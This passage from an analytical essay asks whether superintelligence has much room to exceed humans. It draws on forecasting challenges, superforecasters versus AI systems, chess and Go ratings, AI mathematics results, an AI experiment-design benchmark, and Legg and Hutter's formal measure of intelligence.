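$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2},$$

where *y* is the true outcome, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average among the families whose answers the teams had seen. A perfect prediction scores 1, and giving every family the average scores 0. Among 160 teams, the best score was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 makes the typical error only about 11% smaller than guessing the average, and a score of 0.05 makes it about 2.5% smaller.

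The organisers had also fitted a simple model with four predictors. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was roughly the same outcome measured when the child was nine. The best of the 160 teams did only slightly better than this model.

No human judges took part, so the challenge does not show how much bias would have reduced their accuracy. But it suggests that a person who sensibly weighed four facts about a family would have gained little from the other 13,000 or so, or from a better method. The reason is less clear. Teenagers' lives may be unpredictable six years ahead. The survey may also have missed things that mattered, such as a good teacher or a quarrel with a landlord. Or the roughly 2,100 families may be too few to learn from, as with the small samples that favour simple rules. More or better data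 could help in the last two cases.

### How good the best human forecasters are

World events seem even harder to predict than what happens to families. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked experts' long-term political forecasts for many years and found them no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that such forecasting was impossible. Tetlock then ran the Good Judgment Project, a contest with shorter-range questions, such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union the following June. Most of the best participants, whom he called superforecasters, had no special knowledge of the subjects.

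The project scored them with the Brier score, which applies the squared penalty from the barometer example to both "yes" and "no". For a stated probability *p* and an outcome *o* of 1 or 0, it is

$$(p-o)^2+\big((1-p)-(1-o)\big)^2 = 2(p-o)^2.$$

Scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 2, and always answering 50% scores 0.5. Many researchers halve these scores, which is one reason published figures for the same people can differ. Sotala gives the following scores on the 0-to-2 scale, citing the project's own results, which Barbara Mellers and colleagues published in 2014. The last column shows the probability someone would have to give the correct answer every time to get the same score.

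| Forecaster | Score from 0 to 2 | Score from 0 to 1 | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who always answers 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Other participants, first year | 0.37 | 0.185 | 57% |
| Superforecasters, first year | 0.25 | 0.125 | 65% |
| Superforecasters, second year | 0.07 | 0.035 | 81% |

The first-year gap probably exaggerates the difference in skill, because the organisers chose the superforecasters for their good results that year, and some of them must have been lucky. That luck should not have lasted into the second year, but their score improved. The questions had changed, however, so the improvement does not mean they became three or four times as good. If only one event in ten on a list happens, someone who answers 10% to everything scores 0.18, so a forecaster can get a low score on an easy list without much skill.

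Superforecasters predicted events more accurately 300 days ahead than other participants did 100 days ahead. They worked mostly from public information, so the other participants were far from making the best use of it. The often-repeated claim that superforecasters also beat intelligence analysts with classified data has weaker support, because Sotala traces it to a newspaper columnist quoting an unnamed participant.

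Much of the superforecasters' skill lay in breaking a question into parts. When one of them, Bill Flack, predicted whether scientists would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains, he first checked whether it could still be detectable after so many years. Then he listed the ways it could have got there. Israel or Arafat's Palestinian enemies could have poisoned him, or someone could have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. A person who considered only whether Israel had poisoned Arafat would have missed the other two possibilities.

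### How AI systems compare with them

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an analysis of that year's results, gives their Brier score as 0.081 on the scale from 0 to 1, against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* described a system whose results on the same test were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' results.

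In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were also indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, which means that a gap at least as large in the same direction would appear 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. This doesn't prove that they are, but Cassi's system had also moved ahead of the superforecasters on "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. On "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in early results.

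Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how those people would have done on later questions. The institute had listed the age of the forecasts among its own caveats. Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. Working alone probably did make the superforecasters less accurate, since Sotala reports that teams in the original project beat comparable individuals by 0.02 to 0.10 points on the full scale.

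Good Judgment also suspected that the AI systems were copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. *The copier line*, an analysis of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, found that 442 would have done better by repeating the market price. The superforecasters beat that price by 4.67 points on the benchmark's 100-point index, and Cassi's system by 5.67. Neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for the number of forecasters tested, although *The copier line* argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out. If so, the best system improves on the market price, but only slightly.

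Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a test that avoids the problem of old human forecasts. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems ("bots") answer the same new questions, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. A negative score means the bots did worse. The scale is logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question, a score of -20 means the bots assigned the correct answer a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did.

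| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | -11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | -8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | -17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | -20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | -1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | -0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a summer result far too close to count as a win for the professionals. Individually, people still had an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot, but Metaculus had reported that nine of the ten did so in the spring.

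Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. "Equals" is the safer claim, at least for questions that resolve within a few months. Alexander adds that it is still unclear how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional questions matter more for decisions, but they are harder to score because only one election result happens.

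### Does uncertainty put a cap on intelligence?

If the world is only partly predictable, extra intelligence may eventually stop being useful. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher whom Sotala quotes, argued in 2016 that uncertainty accumulates the further ahead one forecasts, until more computing power no longer helps. He concluded that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes a similar argument from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, differences as small as an atom grow until they have visible effects, so no mind can predict the system far ahead.

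The mathematics is simple. Suppose the error in a forecast starts at size *δ*, doubles every two days, and makes the forecast useless once it reaches size *Δ*. The forecast is then useful for

$$T = 2\log_2\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right)\ \text{days}.$$

If errors double every two days and the starting error is a thousandth of the size that makes a forecast useless, the forecast lasts about 20 days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would extend it to about 40 days, and another thousandfold improvement would extend it to about 60. A careless forecaster who doubles the starting error loses only two days. In a system like this, a superintelligence would not forecast much further ahead than people do, and people's mistakes would shorten their forecasts only slightly.

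Sotala accepts that such limits exist, but replies that their existence does not show that people are close to them. This is plainly right as a matter of logic, but it leaves open how close people are, and in the studies that varies by task. The New York judges were well below the limit, because a model with much the same information did much better. In the Fragile Families Challenge, predictions based on four facts were close to the best that anyone could make with the data.

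For world events, Sotala relied mainly on the superforecasters. Their success shows that most people are well below the ceiling on accuracy, but not that the ceiling is above the best human performance, since superforecasters are people too. He argued that machines could go further because people's mental simulations can usually handle only about three causes at a time, while an AI could consider many more. An AI could also run separate processes to research each part of a question and then combine their findings.

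Systems of roughly this kind now exist. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. So far it has matched the best people but not clearly passed them, whereas AI went well past human mathematicians on some famous problems in the same year. Forecasting may therefore leave less room for improvement than mathematics, with the best people already fairly near the limit. But the bots' score against the professionals rose by almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and a system still improving that fast would also match the best people at some point before passing them. Relying on market prices could also keep AI close to the human level for a while. Several more tournaments should show whether the scores have stopped rising.

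Even if predictions could not become much more accurate, greater intelligence could still help in other ways. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out that people cope with weather mostly by preparing for whatever comes, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball where its path is easy to control. A mind that cannot predict a system may still be able to steer it, or build something that works whatever the system does. Forecasting scores do not measure these abilities, so they probably understate what better minds could achieve.

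### Better reasoning or better data

Better reasoning improves accuracy most where the same kind of decision comes up thousands of times, the records contain useful cues and the people deciding rarely learn how their choices turned out. Bail decisions fit this description, and parole, university admissions and psychiatric diagnosis may too. James Shanteau, a psychologist who compared experts in different professions, listed court judges, parole officers and clinical psychologists among those who perform badly. His good performers included chess masters, accountants and weather forecasters, who find out quickly when they are wrong. That feedback has probably removed many of the errors that a debiased mind would avoid, although chess masters could still gain a great deal from more computation.

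Better reasoning adds little accuracy when the available cues are weak, as they are for predicting a family's circumstances six years ahead. Sotala notes that forecasts of political events are reasonably accurate up to about a year ahead, but that their accuracy falls towards chance after three to five years. Large groups of forecasters may also have little bias left to remove. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although there were systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts that match how often events happen can still be vague. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days has no bias to correct, but could do much better with satellite pictures.

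Better data have sometimes made previously unpredictable domains predictable. Weather forecasting, for example, once relied mostly on guesswork. Sotala also cites a program that used only people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. The method was fairly simple, and its advantage came from evidence that no friend would have read through and counted.

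The fourth premise is therefore true of some domains and false of others, and even where the gains are large, cognitive biases account for only part of them. Reasoning also helps determine which data people collect. Weather forecasters needed a theory of the atmosphere as well as instruments, and somebody had to work out what to measure. A more intelligent mind might improve prediction most by finding cues that nobody had thought to collect, and studies that give people and machines the same records cannot measure that gain.

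## Where machines have passed people, and whether intelligence has one scale

AI has roughly matched the best people at forecasting and surpassed them at chess, Go, parts of mathematics and the design of some AI experiments. These cases test the conclusion of the headroom argument directly, because we can observe better performance instead of inferring from human mistakes that it is possible. They also give some idea of whether freedom from bias contributed much to that performance.

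### Chess and Go

Chess has a standard measure of the gap between two players, the Elo rating. If the stronger player's rating is *D* points higher, that player's expected score per game, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

The highest chess rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and the best programs are rated above 3,500. Under the Elo formula, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about three points in a hundred games against a program rated 3,500. The comparison is rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing other programs.

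An ordinary club player has a rating of about 1,500, nearly 1,400 points below Carlsen's peak. On this scale, the human range is about twice as wide as the gap between the best person and the best program. In Yudkowsky's drawing, by contrast, the village idiot and Einstein sit close together, with most of the line above them. Part of the reason may be that chess leaves the best players little room to improve. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so a nearly perfect player has few extra points to win.

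Much of the machines' advantage comes from search. A chess program examines millions of positions a second, while a person checking one a second would need almost twelve days to get through a million. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares say only that people cannot match the best programs "at least within the time limits of the game".

The effect of search is easier to see in Go. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind reported that its program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 when it could look ahead and 3,055 when it had to play whatever move its neural network first suggested. (Go and chess ratings are on different scales.) The network had also practised on 29 million games against itself, while a professional who played three games a day for fifty years would play about 55,000.

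Freedom from human habits may have helped too. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, and it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a similar program that was first trained on them. The two programs differed in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of human games. A professional's preference for a certain opening also differs from a cognitive bias, though both are systematic and can lose games.

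### Mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where the prime numbers fall, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. He released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof was 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean that people had ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had confirmed it.

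Alpöge put the length at more than 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*), which would take nearly seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Claude's capacity to produce and keep track of so much detail may not be the essential part of the explanation, though it looks like an obvious part, because a version with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, appeared five days later. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein describes the checks that confirmed this shorter version.

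It is also unclear how much credit the machine deserves. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof shows that a mathematician with a machine can do what mathematicians alone had failed to do for 167 years, but not that Claude would have found the proof by itself.

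OpenAI's results from the month before involved much less guidance. The company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

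A mathematician who spent a month on each of 4,000 problems would need more than 300 years, and few people know enough about every branch of mathematics to attempt them all. Breadth of knowledge and the number of attempts probably explain much of this result, but the success rate alone doesn't show how much is due to them and how much to better reasoning. Nobody knows what share of the same problems a good specialist in each field would have solved in a month.

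Making many attempts works especially well in mathematics because a proof can be checked. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a proof each time it tries, and that the tries are independent. After 50 tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92.$$

A reliable checker lets the model discard the failures and keep the success. If the model has no such checker, it can only pick one of its 50 plausible arguments at random, which still gives it just a 5% chance of being right.

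Human biases seem to have little to do with why hard mathematical problems remain unsolved. A mathematician may be overconfident about a favourite approach or give up on a good one too early, and a machine that avoided these mistakes would have some advantage. But base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy don't explain why the Riemann hypothesis has stayed open.

### Designing AI experiments

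In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a skill closer to everyday scientific work, deciding what experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result. They wrote eight new research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and modelling people's preferences. The model or person being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate AI wrote the code and reported the results. Every run used the same separate AI, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each run could use an H100, a chip for AI work, for at most 40 hours.

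Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with experience at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and kept the best attempt on each problem as the standard. They then compared how much chip time a model and the expert needed to reach the same score:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{chip hours the expert needed}}{\text{chip hours the model needed}}.$$

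If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison was demanding because it set the model's typical run against the best of at least two people. But the experts could not use AI to design experiments, so the comparison doesn't show that the model would beat an expert who could.

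A multiplier of 2.3 means reaching the same result sooner, not reaching a much better one. Since December 2025, the best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the expert's, regardless of chip time used, have doubled only about every 14.6 months since 2023.

On these problems, both the models and the experts skillfully recombined existing methods, so the advantage did not come from original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the models' final solutions, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The same was true of the experts' solutions, of which 72% combined existing methods, 20% adjusted a known recipe, and 8% altered a method.

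More thinking helped an older model, Opus 5.0, whose multiplier rose at a higher reasoning setting. When Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep thinking while an experiment ran, it read more widely, wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed conditions for stopping an experiment. Its multiplier rose by a further 38%, although that increase could be due to chance. Machines can apparently gain some of this advantage with extra computation, as Sotala expected. Even so, a run with Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, while an expert's run cost $9,123.

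Freedom from error explains very little of the models' performance. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same training run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, the other leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. Mistaking noise for a real effect is the kind of statistical error that belongs in a list of cognitive biases, and here the experts were better at avoiding it. Fable 5.1 still had an estimated multiplier of about 1.7, but that estimate comes from too few problems to show that it beat the experts.

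### Work that nobody can check quickly

Every TasteVal problem comes with a fast, accurate score that shows whether the latest attempt was an improvement, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with the score visible, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people working without it.

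Machines have done worse on other tests of research without a clear score. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. In TASTE, a test Anthropic published in August 2026, the task is to judge which of two proposals for safety research is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' verdict 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among researchers.

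The gap has at least two possible causes. Models are easiest to train where a computer can mark their answers, so they may have had less useful practice at open-ended work. Or open-ended work may need something that more of the same training will not supply. If the problem is practice, better ways to mark research papers would let machines pass people there too. Easy checking may also make the human level look low in mathematics, since a machine can safely produce thousands of wrong proofs on the way to a right one if a computer rejects the failures, whereas somebody has to read each bad paper.

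### Legg and Hutter's measure

Anyone who wants to say that people are near the bottom of the range of possible intelligence needs a scale for all of these abilities together. The best-known proposal is by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who later worked at Google DeepMind. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they took ten definitions from psychologists and condensed what these had in common into one. Intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote it as a formula:

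$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions in response to what it has observed so far.
- μ is an environment. It takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, as a game does when it pays out for a win.
- *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
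- *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, on some chosen reference computer.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.

The score Υ is therefore a weighted sum of the agent's performance across all environments. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average if simple environments count for more.

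These weights determine which program scores higher. Suppose there are only three environments: a guessing game that takes 2 bits to describe, a maze that takes 4 and chess, which takes 8. A chess program earns rewards of 0.1 in the guessing game, 0.1 in the maze and 1 in chess, while a simple learning program earns 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

| Weighting | Guessing game | Maze | Chess | Chess program's score | Learner's score |
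|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/256 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| All equal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Legg and Hutter's, on a computer with chess built in | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Legg and Hutter wanted the result in the top row. They argue that even a very basic learner is more intelligent than Deep Blue, because it can use simple patterns almost anywhere. But Deep Blue ranks higher if all three environments count equally, or if the reference computer has the rules of chess built in, so that one bit can describe the game.

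Switching to another computer adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, so Legg and Hutter thought the choice of computer mattered little. But each bit removed from a description doubles the corresponding weight. In the table, taking 7 bits off the description of chess multiplies its weight by 128.

Hutter later helped to show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference computer. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) described a reference computer that gives most of the weight to a world where an agent that departs from some arbitrary policy never receives a reward again. An agent that follows the policy then scores almost as high as possible, even if the policy is to do nothing. They also proved that AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible score on its own reference computer, can score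 close to the minimum on another. These reference computers are deliberately contrived, but excluding them would require a definition of a "natural" computer, and Leike and Hutter describe one serious attempt to define one that failed.

The scale is peculiar even with a sensible reference computer. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, though almost all environments take more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason for giving more weight to environments with shorter descriptions.

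Legg and Hutter left open where people would rank on their scale. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for handling sights, sounds and other human sensations, so Legg and Hutter wondered whether some learning programs might score about as well as people. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest description of an environment. A practical test would have to use a sample of environments, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that any such sample will be biased because nobody can list every environment.

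### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think that better weights would not solve the problem. They accept something close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. But there are a great many possible goals and environments, and they see no principled way to sort these into types or weight them. If one researcher's model gives a machine an intelligence of 3.56, another equally plausible model will give a very different number.

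They argue that human achievements are no help in choosing the weights, because those achievements reflect what our species happens to be good at. It would be unfair for a dolphin to mark people down because they can't sense electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and it is just as unfair for people to mark down a chess program because it can't find city hall. IQ scores don't settle the matter either, because even if puzzle-solving goes along with other abilities in people, it may not in a machine.

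They call AI a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would show. The results in mathematics and open-ended research fit this description well, as does the mixture of human and non-human biases in language models. They conclude that a single absurd mistake or brilliant performance does not establish whether a machine is intelligent in general. This also counts against the headroom argument, since it would be just as hasty to place humans on a general scale because they fail the Linda problem.

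*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), by contrast, argues that nothing in principle prevents researchers from inventing scales for mental abilities, as scientists did for length and temperature. The temperature scale was built on chosen reference points such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and James Watt's horsepower can describe both a mill and a light bulb. The analogy works best for one ability at a time, as with chess ratings, because horsepower measures only a mill's power and doesn't combine it with the mill's weight and price. A common scale would also be of limited use if tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa.

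### Beating people at nearly every task that matters

The most convincing reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel works without a single scale of intelligence. They quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". If a machine does better than people on every task in a list, its overall score is higher however the tasks are weighted, as long as no weight is negative.

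The reply still works if the machine loses on a few tasks. Suppose it beats people by 10 points on 98 tasks and loses by 20 points on the other two. If those two tasks have a combined weight of *w*, people come out ahead only when

$$20w>10(1-w),$$

which means that the two tasks must carry more than a third of the total weight. Somebody could choose such weights, but they would have to explain why two tasks out of a hundred matter so much. There may sometimes be a good explanation. If one of them is judging which research is worth doing, and progress on many of the others depends on it, a third might not be unreasonable.

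One agent can be at least as good as another at every task and better at some only if the list of tasks is limited. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent meets this standard against any other when the list includes every environment a computer could simulate. For any agent, one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what that agent would do and punishes everything else. For example, a machine cannot beat a stone in an environment that rewards lying still. For the same reason, a machine cannot beat people in every environment.

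Choosing the tasks that matter to people is anthropocentric, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say, but it is appropriate when the question is whether machines could outdo people at science, strategy or persuasion. The remaining disagreement is about what machines will be like. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some strengths as long as brains and machines have different designs, so they consider a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities much more likely than a machine that is better at virtually everything. Machines' abilities are uneven today, which supports their view, but the areas where people lead may shrink.

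Whether the gaps in machines' abilities shrink depends partly on how far skill at one task carries over to another. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, but they think the word describes a real difference. They imagine two newcomers to a town, Alice, who memorises the route to each shop, and Beth, who studies the map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can also avoid traffic and get to places she has never been. Unlike a machine that learns like Alice, one that learns like Beth would close many gaps at once, without separate training for each.

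A machine that beat people at every task on the list would rank above them, but this would not show that people are near the bottom of any scale. A runner can win every race by only a tenth of a second. To say how far below the machine people are, we have to measure the gaps, and the measurements so far are in different units. They include 97% of the points in chess and a little under half the chip time in TasteVal, and there is no way to convert one into the other.
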